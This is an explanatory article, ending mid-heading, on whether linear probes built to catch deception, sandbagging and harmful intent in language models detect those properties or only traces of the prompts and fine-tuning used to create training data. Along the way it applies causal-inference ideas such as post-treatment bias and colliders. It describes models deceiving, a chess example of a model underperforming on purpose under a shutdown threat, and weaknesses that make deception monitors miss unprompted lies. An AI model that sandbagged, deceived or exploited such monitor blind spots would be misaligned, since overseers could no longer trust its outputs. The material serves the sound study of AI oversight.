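# Do probes for deception and harmful intent detect the property or the traces of earlier interventions?

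## What probes measure and where their training examples come from

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to predict whether some property is present. Researchers first used probes to study how models handle grammar and word meaning. More recently, they have used them to look for deception, harmful requests and deliberate underperformance. A model's output may look innocent when the reasoning behind it was not, so people who monitor models have reason to examine the internal numbers. Probes also add little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model already computes those numbers when it answers.

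A probe learns from labelled examples. For deception, researchers usually produce these examples by instructing the model to lie or training it to. A probe can then score well by detecting the instruction or traces of the training, so a high score does not show whether it detects deception or only the intervention used to produce it.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and computes 8,192 activations per token at each layer, so a 100-token reply produces about 65 million activations.

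Each layer adds to the list it receives. In simplified form, the update that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give is

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

where h is the list for one token. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's list separately. The activations at the last word of a reply can therefore carry information about anything earlier in the conversation, including instructions that came before the user's first message.

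A linear probe gives each number in h a weight, multiplies, and adds up the results. The score is w·h, where w is the list of weights. The simplest way to find w is the difference of class means. Researchers run the model on positive examples (say, deceptive replies) and negative examples (honest ones), record h at a chosen layer, average within each class and subtract:

w = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

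Logistic regression, the other common method, converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where b is a constant. It adjusts w and b step by step to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible, penalizing confident mistakes most heavily. Because it fits the individual examples rather than only the two class averages used by the difference of means, it can often separate the classes better.

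Logistic regression has a weakness that Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe in *The Geometry of Truth*. If a model represents truth along one direction in activation space and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts the probe's weight vector w away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature. The difference of means does not tilt if the unrelated feature is equally common in both classes, because the feature then averages out. An instruction that precedes every positive example and no negative one does not meet this condition, since it is completely confounded with the label.

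A probe scores each token in a reply, so its builders also have to reduce those scores to one. Some average over the whole reply, while others use the score of the last token or the highest-scoring stretch.

Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, but leaves open whether the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues add a problem that matters more here, which is that the probe may work by detecting a feature that merely accompanies the property in the training data.

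### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Suppose a probe scores four deceptive replies at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest replies at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The probe flags every reply that scores above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four deceptive replies, a share known as its recall, which is 75% here. It also flags one of the five honest replies, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false-positive rate to zero and the recall to 50%.

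AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against false-positive rate) measures how well a probe ranks examples, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The replies above form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the deceptive reply has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A figure well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

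A detector with a good AUROC can still be unusable. If a service handled a million conversations a day, a hundred of them deceptive, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. All these measures also depend on which negatives the test contains. If every deceptive reply in the test followed an instruction to deceive and no honest reply did, a probe that perfectly detected the instruction would reach an AUROC of 1.

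### Five things a probe might read

The simplest candidate for an example of deception is a false statement. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", labeled by whether they are true of the world. However, a model can make a false statement out of ignorance, for instance about an event after its training data ended, and that is not a lie.

A probe may instead target statements that the model believes are false, which requires some account of what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They ask the neutral question three times, add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026),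 in *Telling FIBS*, also accept as evidence a clear statement of the fact earlier in the conversation, such as a software tool's output, or training text on which the model could not have done well without learning the fact. They call a statement that the model believes false a "knowing falsehood", so a knowing falsehood can be true if the model's belief is mistaken.

Intending to mislead is different from stating something one believes to be false. A model that writes a villain's lines produces statements it believes false without misleading anyone, while a careful selection of true statements can mislead badly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to create a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, and contrasts it with conditioned responses. A model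 fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice is probably giving a conditioned response. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a view of what the opponent will conclude, and would play differently against a different opponent. A single transcript rarely shows which of these has happened, so researchers have to vary the situation, especially what the audience already believes, and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

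Harm in the user's request must also be distinguished from harmful intent in the model. Kramár and colleagues built probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a request is harmful even if the model refuses it, but a model that refuses shows no harmful intent of its own. A model can also have harmful intent when the user asked for nothing bad, as when an AI agent with an ordinary programming job also works towards a hidden goal that the user never mentioned.

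Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test by a model that can do better, overlaps with these categories. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chess. The prompt gives the model's recent rating as 1160 and threatens permanent shutdown if the rating exceeds 1200. The model then does not choose the move that leads to mate in two, although it picks that move when the prompt contains no threat. Weak players also miss mates, so identifying sandbagging requires separate evidence that the model can do better. Sandbagging often also involves a knowing falsehood, because the model presents the bad move as its final choice when challenged.

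### Why researchers manufacture deception

Hopkins and colleagues note that labeling a reply as a lie requires establishing that it is false and that the model knew it was false. Checking whether the reply is false is easy, but establishing what the model knew requires an inference about its internal state, which is roughly what the probe is supposed to provide. The difficulty also arises in practice. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, review their candidate lies with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed.

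Natural examples of deception are rare because developers train chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless. By 2026, AI agents had tried to mislead people in several real incidents, which Hollinsworth and colleagues cite as a reason to want better monitors. But interpreting each incident takes an investigation, and a probe needs hundreds or thousands of positive examples with comparable negatives.

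Researchers studying human deception faced the same obstacle, because people are bad at recognising lies in existing material. According to *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), researchers built the field's first sizable dataset by paying crowd workers to review hotel stays they had only imagined. A classifier trained on these reviews may learn to detect paid writing rather than deception.

The easiest way to get a language model to deceive is through the system prompt, text that a developer or researcher places before the conversation to set the model's instructions and role. It can order the model to lie, give it a character with something to hide, or describe a situation in which honesty has drawbacks. The most direct version pairs an instruction to be honest with an instruction to be deceptive. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues,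 2025) tested instruction-pair probes, which are trained on data made this way. Researchers can also write the lie themselves and have the model process it as though the model had written it. Hollinsworth and colleagues made about three quarters of their 163,016 transcripts from existing datasets, to which they added follow-up questions such as "Did you answer accurately?" and honest or dishonest answers.

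Labels of this kind assume that the model interprets the scenario as its designers intended. Smith and colleagues doubt that it always does. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but added stage directions about its posture and gaze, which looks more like writing fiction than trying to deceive anyone. A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues wrote in the system prompt that Gemini was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to that identity so consistently that they think its claim to be Qwen is better described as honest.

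Other interventions change the model. In fine-tuning, researchers train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Most chat models have undergone a form of fine-tuning called refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline certain kinds of request. As a side effect, harmful requests and upcoming refusals tend to occur together in ordinary data from these models.

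Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train an adapter instead, a small set of weights added to the model, whose original weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer that multiplied its input by a matrix W now multiplies it by W + BA, and training changes only the thin matrices B and A. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the almost 17 million in W. The adapter is still part of the computation at every token, whatever the text is about.

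A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show some behaviour so that they can test detectors on it. One might have a hidden goal and deny it, and another might misbehave only after a trigger phrase. Researchers know what they trained the model to do but know less about what it believes, because ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions, which may be nothing more than reflexes, as Smith and colleagues point out. Cooney, Africa and Irving conclude in *Did you lie?* that existing model organisms often fail to meet the basic requirement that the model verifiably believes the opposite of what it outputs.

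### The match and the smoke

Each of these interventions can change activations in more than one way. An instruction to deceive may lead the model to deceive, which may then show in its activations. But the instruction is also in the context, so attention can carry information about it to every later token whether or not the model obeys. Fine-tuning on deceptive answers may make the model deceptive and also change its computation in ways unrelated to honesty. A trace is a change in activations that an intervention causes other than through the property the probe's builders want to detect.

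Suppose an engineer tests a smoke detector by setting fire to a cushion in half of the rooms in a building, always with a match from the same box. The detector has one sensor for smoke and one for the sulphur fumes from the match head. In the rooms with a fire, the sensors read 1 for smoke and 3 for sulphur, and in the other rooms they both read 0. She sets the weights by the difference of means, which gives 1 for smoke and 3 for sulphur. Every room with a fire then scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 and every other room scores 0, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.

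The engineer sets the alarm threshold halfway, at 5, and sells the detector. When a customer strikes a match and blows it out, the score is 9 and the alarm sounds, although there is no fire. In another house, a faulty wire sets the curtains alight, but the score is 1 and the alarm does not sound. Logistic regression would have produced the same direction, because smoke and sulphur always occur together in the engineer's rooms.

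If every deceptive example in a probe's training data comes from an intervention, such as an instruction to deceive or fine-tuning, and no honest example does, the probe may detect traces of the intervention instead of deception. More examples of the same two kinds would not reveal the error. Researchers need examples of the intervention without deception, or of deception without the intervention. The first kind includes honest replies under an instruction to deceive and replies from a model fine-tuned in the same way on something harmless. The second kind is deception that nobody prompted or trained, and researchers have very few confirmed examples of it.

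## What causal inference says about variables measured after a treatment

Statisticians and social scientists encountered a related problem long before probes existed. In an experiment on people, the treatment usually changes more than the outcome being studied. If analysts then sort or filter participants by one of those other changes, their comparison of treated and untreated participants can be badly biased, even if the treatment was randomly assigned. The theory that explains this bias also helps identify what can go wrong with a probe.

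### Post-treatment variables, mediators and colliders

A treatment is whatever an experimenter does to some units and not to others. The units may be people, schools or, in a probe study, a model's replies. A post-treatment variable is one that the treatment can affect, and Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, add that it also affects the outcome. A variable measured after the treatment is not always post-treatment in this sense. The treatment cannot change a participant's age, even if researchers ask for it afterwards, but it may change an opinion recorded then.

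A mediator is a variable on a causal path from the treatment to the outcome. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a training programme for unemployed people that may improve their mental health partly by making them more effective at looking for work. The part of the effect that comes through job searching is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

A collider is a variable with two or more causes. Suppose speed and skill are unrelated among football players in general, but a club signs only players who are fast or skilful. Being signed is then a collider, and because every slow player at the club is skilful, speed and skill are negatively correlated among its players. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) uses "collider bias" for the bias that results either from studying only a subset, as in this example,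 or from adjusting for the collider statistically. Conditioning on something that the collider influences can also cause the bias.

A variable measured after a treatment can be both a mediator and a collider, and this causes most of the problems with such variables. For example, how well people look for work may depend on both the programme and how healthy they were when they joined it.

### Equal values, different people

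Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, imagine a school that gives a civics class to randomly chosen students so researchers can test whether it makes them more likely to vote. After the class, the researchers measure each student's interest in politics and, to compare similar students, look only at those with low interest.

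Suppose the class has no effect on voting, and the school has three groups of students of equal size. Students from rich families are interested in politics with or without the class, and 80% of them vote. Students from middle-income families become interested only if they take the class, and 60% vote. Students from poor families stay uninterested either way, and 40% vote.

Among students who took the class, only the poor ones still have low interest, so turnout in the low-interest group is 40%. Among students who did not take it, the low-interest group contains both the middle-income and the poor students, and turnout is 50%. The class seems to reduce voting by 10 points. The difference is the same among high-interest students, whose turnout is 70% with the class and 80% without it. A researcher who controls for interest by averaging the two comparisons finds a drop of 10 points. Comparing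 all the students who took the class with all those who did not gives 60% turnout in both groups, which correctly shows no effect.

Potential-outcome notation makes the error visible. Let T be 1 for a student who takes the class and 0 for one who does not, let M be interest and let Y be voting. Each student has two potential values of interest: M(1), the value with the class, and M(0), the value without it. Y(1) and Y(0) are defined in the same way. Researchers see only one value from each pair, since no student both takes the class and misses it. If chance decides who takes the class, then

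P(Y | T = 1, M = m) = P(Y(1) | M(1) = m)

P(Y | T = 0, M = m) = P(Y(0) | M(0) = m)

The condition on the right selects different students in the two lines. Only the poor students have M(1) = low, but both the poor and the middle-income students have M(0) = low. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, comparing the two lines generally has no causal meaning unless M(1) = M(0), meaning the treatment does not affect M.

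Ding and Li trace the warning against adjusting for post-treatment variables to a 1957 paper by William Cochran and to Rosenbaum's 1984 paper, *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*. Rosenbaum found that in observational studies, where nobody randomised the treatment, either adjusting for a post-treatment variable or leaving it out can bias the estimate, so he did not rule out adjustment altogether.

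Researchers often ignore the warning against conditioning on variables that the treatment could have affected, even in randomised experiments. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, and found that 35 conditioned on such a variable. In nine of those, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment had affected that variable.

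Their own experiment shows how large the bias can be. They asked 1,234 people whether Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court, should keep her seat, and told a random half that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This lowered her support by 0.21 on a four-point scale. They then split the participants by their answers to a question, asked after the treatment, about how close they felt to Eid's politics. Trump's endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 among those who felt close to her and lower it by 0.46 among the others. But the endorsement had made Eid look more conservative, so those who felt close to her after hearing of it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing of it.

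Montgomery and colleagues consider it inadequate to test whether the treatment changed the average of M, a common defence, because finding no difference does not establish that the effect is exactly zero. The treatment may also raise M for some people and lower it for others, leaving the average unchanged. By the same reasoning, two language models with equal refusal rates may still refuse different requests.

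### Officials who reply to everyone

In *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, Coppock (2018) analyses a case in which the outcome does not exist for some people. Researchers e-mailed American election officials to ask what a voter needs to bring, signing some messages with a Latino name and others with a non-Latino white name. Officials answered 70.5% of the messages with white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. To find out whether the replies to Latino names were also less friendly, the researchers compared friendliness among the officials who had replied.

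The name affected who replied, so the two sets of replies come from different sets of officials. Some officials would answer either name, some only one, and some neither. An official who answers only white names would send no reply to a Latino name, so there is no reply whose friendliness could be measured. If such officials write curt replies, they lower the average friendliness of the replies to white names, and discrimination looks milder than it is.

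Frangakis and Rubin proposed a way to define a sensible comparison in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002). They group units by the pair of potential values (M(1), M(0)), and call each group a principal stratum. The treatment decides which of the two values researchers observe, but it does not change the pair. An official's stratum therefore works like a characteristic that was there before the treatment, and the effect within it,

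E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M(1) = m₁, M(0) = m₀],

compares the same officials under both names. In the audit, this makes sense only for those who always reply.

We can't observe which officials are always-repliers. Given the two reply rates, they could make up anywhere from 35.3% (70.5 + 64.8 − 100) to 64.8% of officials. Coppock calculated the most extreme effects that the data allow in this group, and they ranged from 66 points less friendly to 65 points more friendly, so the data barely narrow down the effect.

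He also tried two alternatives. The first used the experiment's pairs of similar officials and kept the 719 pairs in which both had replied. If all of these officials are always-repliers, which nobody can verify, Latino names made replies about 5.5 points less likely to be friendly. The second counted a missing reply as not friendly, which changes the question but gives every official an outcome. Latino names then lowered the share of officials who sent a friendly reply by 6 points, a statistically clear effect. The original comparison among repliers had found a drop of 3.5 points that could have been chance.

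A plausible assumption can narrow the range considerably. *A First Course in Causal Inference* works through a trial of two ventilator settings for patients with severe lung injury, in which the outcome was whether survivors could breathe unaided by day 28. On the newer setting, 74.7% of patients survived, against 64.6% on the traditional one. The assumption is that the newer setting killed nobody who would have lived on the traditional one. Survivors on the traditional setting would then have survived on either, as *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* explains for trials of this kind. Survivors on the newer setting also include the patients it saved, who make up 10.1% of all patients. The two ends of the range come from supposing that all of these saved patients could breathe unaided, or that none could. For patients who would survive on either setting,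 the newer one reduced the chance of breathing unaided by between 1.9 and 17.6 percentage points. Given the statistical uncertainty around these figures, the effect could still be zero.

*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that principal stratification describes an unknown subset of people, which may be tiny or empty, and relies on assumptions that no real experiment could refute.

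### From people to probes

None of these works discusses probes, so applying them to probes is an extension of their reasoning. Let T be the intervention, such as an instruction to deceive, D the target property, such as deception, and A the activations. The intervention can change the activations along two paths:

T → D → A

T → A

The upper path runs through the deception itself, and the lower path is the trace. There is good reason to think direct paths like the lower one exist. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests, for example, that a model fine-tuned on texts with a common theme can reduce its training error by constantly representing that theme. The arrow from D to A is a simplification, because a model's deception is part of its computation, whereas smoke is outside the smoke detector.

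Mediation analysis gives this picture a precise form. Write A(t, d) for the activations under intervention t when the property has value d, and D(1) and D(0) for the model's behaviour with and without the intervention. The average change in activations is then the sum of two parts:

E[A(1, D(1))] − E[A(0, D(0))] = trace + part due to deception

trace = E[A(1, D(0)) − A(0, D(0))]

part due to deception = E[A(1, D(1)) − A(1, D(0))]

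If researchers label their examples by the instruction, the left-hand side is exactly the weight vector of a difference-of-means probe. The probe therefore adds the trace of the instruction and the deception together. Researchers cannot tell from the data how much each contributes, because the split depends on A(1, D(0)), which describes a model that receives the instruction to deceive but behaves as it would have without it. Nobody can observe that combination for a reply in which the instruction changes the behaviour.

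Researchers can make four mistakes here. They can use the intervention as the label for the property, select examples on an outcome that the intervention affects, control for a consequence of the property, or dismiss a real mediator as a mere trace. Only selecting on an affected outcome and controlling for a consequence are post-treatment bias in the strict sense, because both condition on something that a cause under study has changed. The intervention is a faulty proxy for the property, so using it as the label causes errors even if researchers keep every example and control for nothing. Dismissing a mediator is a mistake about which causal path produced the effect.

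### The intervention as a stand-in for the property

Suppose researchers instruct a model to deceive in 500 responses and to be honest in another 500. The model does not always obey, and careful checking of each response gives these counts:

| Instruction | Lies | Honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 450 | 50 |
| Be honest | 25 | 475 |

A probe that detects only the instruction would score every response in the top row 1 and every response in the bottom row 0. It would flag 450 of the 475 lies, a recall of 94.7%, and 50 of the 525 honest responses, a false-positive rate of 9.5%. Of the 249,375 pairs of a lie and an honest response, the lie would score higher in 450 × 475 = 213,750, and the two would tie in 34,375. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.926.

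Within either row, every response has the same score, so the probe ranks lies and honest responses no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Many readers would still take the AUROC of 0.926 across both rows as good evidence that the probe detects deception. If the researchers had used the instruction itself as the label, the AUROC would have been 1.0. Checking the labels by hand lowered it to 0.926 but did not expose the problem.

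Medical researchers have a similar problem when they replace an outcome that takes decades to observe with a quick measurement, such as a count of immune cells in an HIV trial. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives two conditions for a good substitute: if the treatment does not change the substitute, it should not change the outcome, and if it does change the substitute, it should change the outcome too. If an instruction to deceive never makes this model more honest, then 5% of the responses would be lies under either instruction and 10% would be honest under either. In those 15%, the instruction changes the probe's score without changing whether the model lies, so the score fails the second condition.

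Something like this seems to have happened in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Most of the lies came from responses with an added instruction to deceive, and the detectors separated these from truthful responses with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00. For lies told without such an instruction, the AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.72. At the threshold in use, the detector caught 9% of the unprompted lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Unprompted lies were only about 4% of the larger model's lies, so missing almost all of them barely affects overall recall. Unprompted lies may also be subtler or harder to label correctly, so the gap does not prove that the detector was responding to the instruction.

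Probes for other properties have the same weakness. *CogBias* (2026) tried to detect cognitive biases in language models with a probe, which classified all 30 types of bias with 100% accuracy. Such uniform success across very different biases was suspicious, and the paper concludes that the probe was detecting the instruction in the prompt. It also cites the probe's failure on a second model (49.7% accuracy), but this is weaker evidence because different models can represent the same thing along different directions.

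The two explanations can be separated only by comparing responses given under the same instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes questions that allow this comparison, in which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so obeying conflicts with telling the truth.

### Selecting on an outcome that the intervention affects

Now suppose researchers want a probe for harmful requests and collect activations from two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without. They send each version 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests, so training and harmfulness are unrelated by design. The trained version refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The untrained version refuses 20% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. The researchers care most about requests that get through, so they keep only those that the model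 answered:

| Model | Harmful, answered | Harmless, answered | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 25 | 225 | 10% |
| Untrained | 200 | 250 | 44% |

Whether a model answers depends on both its safety training and the request, so answering is a collider. Among the answered requests, harmful ones are much more likely to have been answered by the version without safety training. On these requests, a detector that picks up only whether the model had safety training, and scores the version without it higher, reaches an AUROC of 0.68. On the full set of 1,000, its AUROC would be 0.5.

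The same problem appears among the refused requests. The untrained version refused 50 requests, all of them harmful, while the trained version refused 250, of which 225 were harmful. The same detector scores 0.59 on these requests. Training and harmfulness are unrelated overall, but training predicts harmfulness among both refused and non-refused requests, just as the civics class seemed to reduce voting among both interested and uninterested students.

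The comparable requests are those in the principal stratum that both versions would answer. If both versions received the same 500 requests, and safety training only adds refusals, both would answer the 25 harmful and 225 harmless requests that the trained version answered. On those requests alone, harmful content is equally common in the two versions, and the detector falls back to 0.5. Coppock could not identify his always-repliers because each official saw only one name. Researchers can look for the equivalent requests by sending each one to both versions of a model, but a model that picks its words partly at random may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next.

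Quality control can also introduce selection. In the earlier example, researchers might discard the 50 honest responses under the instruction to deceive and the 25 lies under the instruction to be honest, reasoning that the instruction had not worked. On the remaining 925 responses, the probe that reads only the instruction would have a perfect AUROC. Political scientists do something similar when they drop participants who fail a check on whether they took in the treatment. Montgomery and colleagues advise against this because the people who fail under one treatment may differ from those who fail under another.

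### Controlling for a consequence of the property

Deceptive replies may be longer than honest ones because the model adds a cover story. If so, a researcher who compares lies and honest replies of equal length, to check that a probe isn't only measuring length, also removes part of deception's effect on the activations. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) calls this overadjustment bias, and also uses the term for controlling for a proxy for the intermediate variable.

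A second distortion comes on top. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*, separates the two for linear models:

estimate = total effect − effect through the controlled variable + unintended bias

Suppose that a lie directly raises one activation by 3. It also makes the reply one unit longer, and each unit of length raises the activation by 2, so the total effect of lying is 5. Each unit of question difficulty also makes the reply one unit longer, and it directly raises the activation by 1. Length varies as much by chance as it does because of difficulty, and lying is unrelated to both difficulty and the chance variation.

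If the researcher controls for length but has not measured difficulty, the estimated effect of lying is 2.5 instead of the total effect of 5. Controlling for length removes the effect that runs through length, which is 2. The other 0.5 is lost because a cover story makes a lie longer, so an honest reply of the same length tends to answer a harder question. The lies in the comparison therefore come from easier questions, which lowers their activations. The estimate is also too low for a researcher who wants only the part of the effect that does not run through length, which is 3.

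Controlling for length can still be right if the instruction to deceive also asked for a detailed answer. The extra length would then come from the instruction, and matching on length would remove part of the instruction's trace. Lying and length would also be correlated if lying itself made answers longer, so researchers have to know how they produced the examples before they can decide whether to control for length.

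### Mistaking a mediator for a trace

If telling a model to deceive makes it deceive, a good detector's score should rise, so the rise alone is not a reason to dismiss a probe.

The counts from the 1,000 instructed responses show how little such a rise reveals. A perfect deception detector would flag all 475 lies and nothing else. Those lies make up 90% of the responses under the instruction to deceive and 5% of those under the instruction to be honest, so the detector would have an AUROC of 0.925 as a detector of the instruction. The probe that read only the instruction had an AUROC of 0.926 as a detector of lies. Each therefore looks like a slightly imperfect version of the other. Removing everything that distinguishes the two instructions from the activations would also remove most of the information about deception.

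Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) favour the path through deception, arguing in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of particular lies. This would explain why the choice of instructions accounts for 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance, since different instructions could produce different kinds of intent. The figure fits a trace equally well, because a probe that responds to the wording of its training instructions should also depend heavily on which instructions were used.

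### What a late measurement can still show

Sometimes researchers can measure an important variable only after the treatment, or have a reason to prefer measuring it then. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, study this for moderators, the variables that the size of a treatment's effect depends on. In their example, an experiment in Kenya's Rift Valley, some participants heard a generic campaign speech and others heard one that also raised the issue of land. The researchers wanted to know whether the land speech won more support among people who felt insecure about their land.

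Asking about land before the speech may make people think about land and change how they respond to the speech, but if interviewers ask afterwards, the speech may have changed the answer. Researchers want to estimate the effect of the speech on insecure people minus its effect on secure people. Since support is either yes or no, this difference must lie between −2 and 2. Blackwell and colleagues prove that when interviewers ask afterwards, randomisation alone can never narrow the range further than −1 to 1, so such data cannot show which group responded more strongly.

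Two further assumptions help. One is that asking after a speech can change people's reported insecurity in only one direction, say upwards. The other is that the generic speech does not change it at all. If a share q₀ of people report insecurity after the generic speech and a larger share q₁ after the land speech, the width of the range is at most

(q₁ − q₀) / (q₀(1 − q₀))

With 40% and 45%, the width is at most 0.05/0.24, or about 0.21, and the data can be informative. With 40% and 60%, the width can reach 0.83.

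Researchers who doubt these assumptions can ask how many people's answers would have to change before the conclusion fails. In the Kenyan data, the smallest share of changed answers that fits the results is about 2%. If only that share changed, the land speech's effect was between 38 and 64 points larger on insecure people. At 7%, the range reaches zero. At 12%, which Blackwell and colleagues consider a reasonable value, it runs from −102 to 114 points. These ranges leave out sampling error. Including it makes the result compatible with zero even at 2%.

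In a probe study, the moderator might be whether the model believes the statement it is making, and the outcome might be whether the probe flags the reply. A system prompt can change what a model believes, as may have happened when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, so a belief measured under that prompt is a post-treatment variable. Judging by the Kenyan figures, even a small share of changed beliefs could leave it unclear whether the probe responds more strongly to statements that the model believes false. With language models, researchers can at least avoid priming by asking about the belief in one conversation and giving the instruction to deceive in another, so that the question cannot influence the reply.

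## Deception probes trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive

Instruction-pair probes explicitly use an intervention, the instruction to be honest or deceptive, as the label for deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple facts could detect a model hiding insider trading. Others soon adopted the method, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used it to search for deliberate underperformance. The probes have performed much worse in later tests on other kinds of lies, role-play and fiction.

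### One statement, two instructions

As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, researchers take a short list of simple facts and put a system prompt before each one, either "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "a dishonest person". They insert the fact as the model's reply, for example "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", so the model processes the text without generating any of it. They then record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five, and fit a logistic regression on them to predict which prompt preceded the fact.

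Dropping the last five tokens keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true. At "The blue whale is the", the sentence could still turn out true or false. The reply's words are the same under both prompts, so any difference in the activations must come from the prompt, through attention.

The training label therefore records the instruction and nothing else. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the statements are true scientific facts, so the training data contain no falsehoods, knowing or otherwise. Let D be 1 if the reply is a knowing falsehood. D is then 0 in every training example, and the difference between the class means, in the notation used earlier, is

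E[A(1, 0)] − E[A(0, 0)]

which is entirely trace. Now let D be an intention to mislead. The instruction may create that intention before the reply reveals anything, in which case the difference contains both the trace and the deception. Whether the training data contain any deception at all thus depends on what the builders mean by it.

Using true statements also links the "deceptive" class to disobedience. A model told to be dishonest disobeys when it states a fact, while a model told to be honest obeys when it states the same fact. Cutting off the end of each statement weakens this link, but a model can often guess how "The blue whale is the" will continue.

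### High scores and the tests behind them

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama 3.3 70B in several scenarios, including concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety tests. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Jayabahu (2026) cites these results in *The Truth Was Never Gone* as evidence that such probes transfer well. According to Cooney and colleagues, the reported recall was at least 96% when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies.

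Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each reply and picks the threshold that 1% of replies exceed. The code instead takes the 99th percentile of all token scores pooled across replies, so long replies count for more than short ones. With the threshold set as described, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROCs.

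*AgentDecept* (2026) also shows how much the threshold matters. Its probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a 2% false-positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that Gemini had written. It could therefore detect only signs of deception that GLM picked up from the text, and had no access to Gemini's own intentions.

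Both false-positive rates also come from ordinary or neutral exchanges, which give nobody a reason to deceive. A probe that responded to any prompt that makes dishonesty relevant would rarely flag these exchanges, but it would still flag honest replies in the scenarios where detecting deception matters. Natarajan and colleagues note that the original probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

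A high AUROC is also weak evidence that a probe detects deception if the honest and deceptive replies in the test came from different prompts. The role-playing scenarios give a character an incentive either to tell the truth or to deceive, so the scenario tends to predict the label. In the sandbagging test, nearly all the deceptive answers are to questions about hazardous subjects and nearly all the honest ones are to general questions, so the subject almost determines the label. It is harder to attribute the insider-trading result to an instruction, because nobody tells the model to lie about the trade.

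Later benchmarks vary in the same respect. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects honest and lying replies from open models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the benchmark's instructed lies are replies in which the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. In the "convincing game", the model is instructed to convince the user of something that it otherwise denies about itself, such as being human. The default instruction-pair probe reached an AUROC of 0.984 on this game with Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.518 on sandbagging.

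### Two thousand probes

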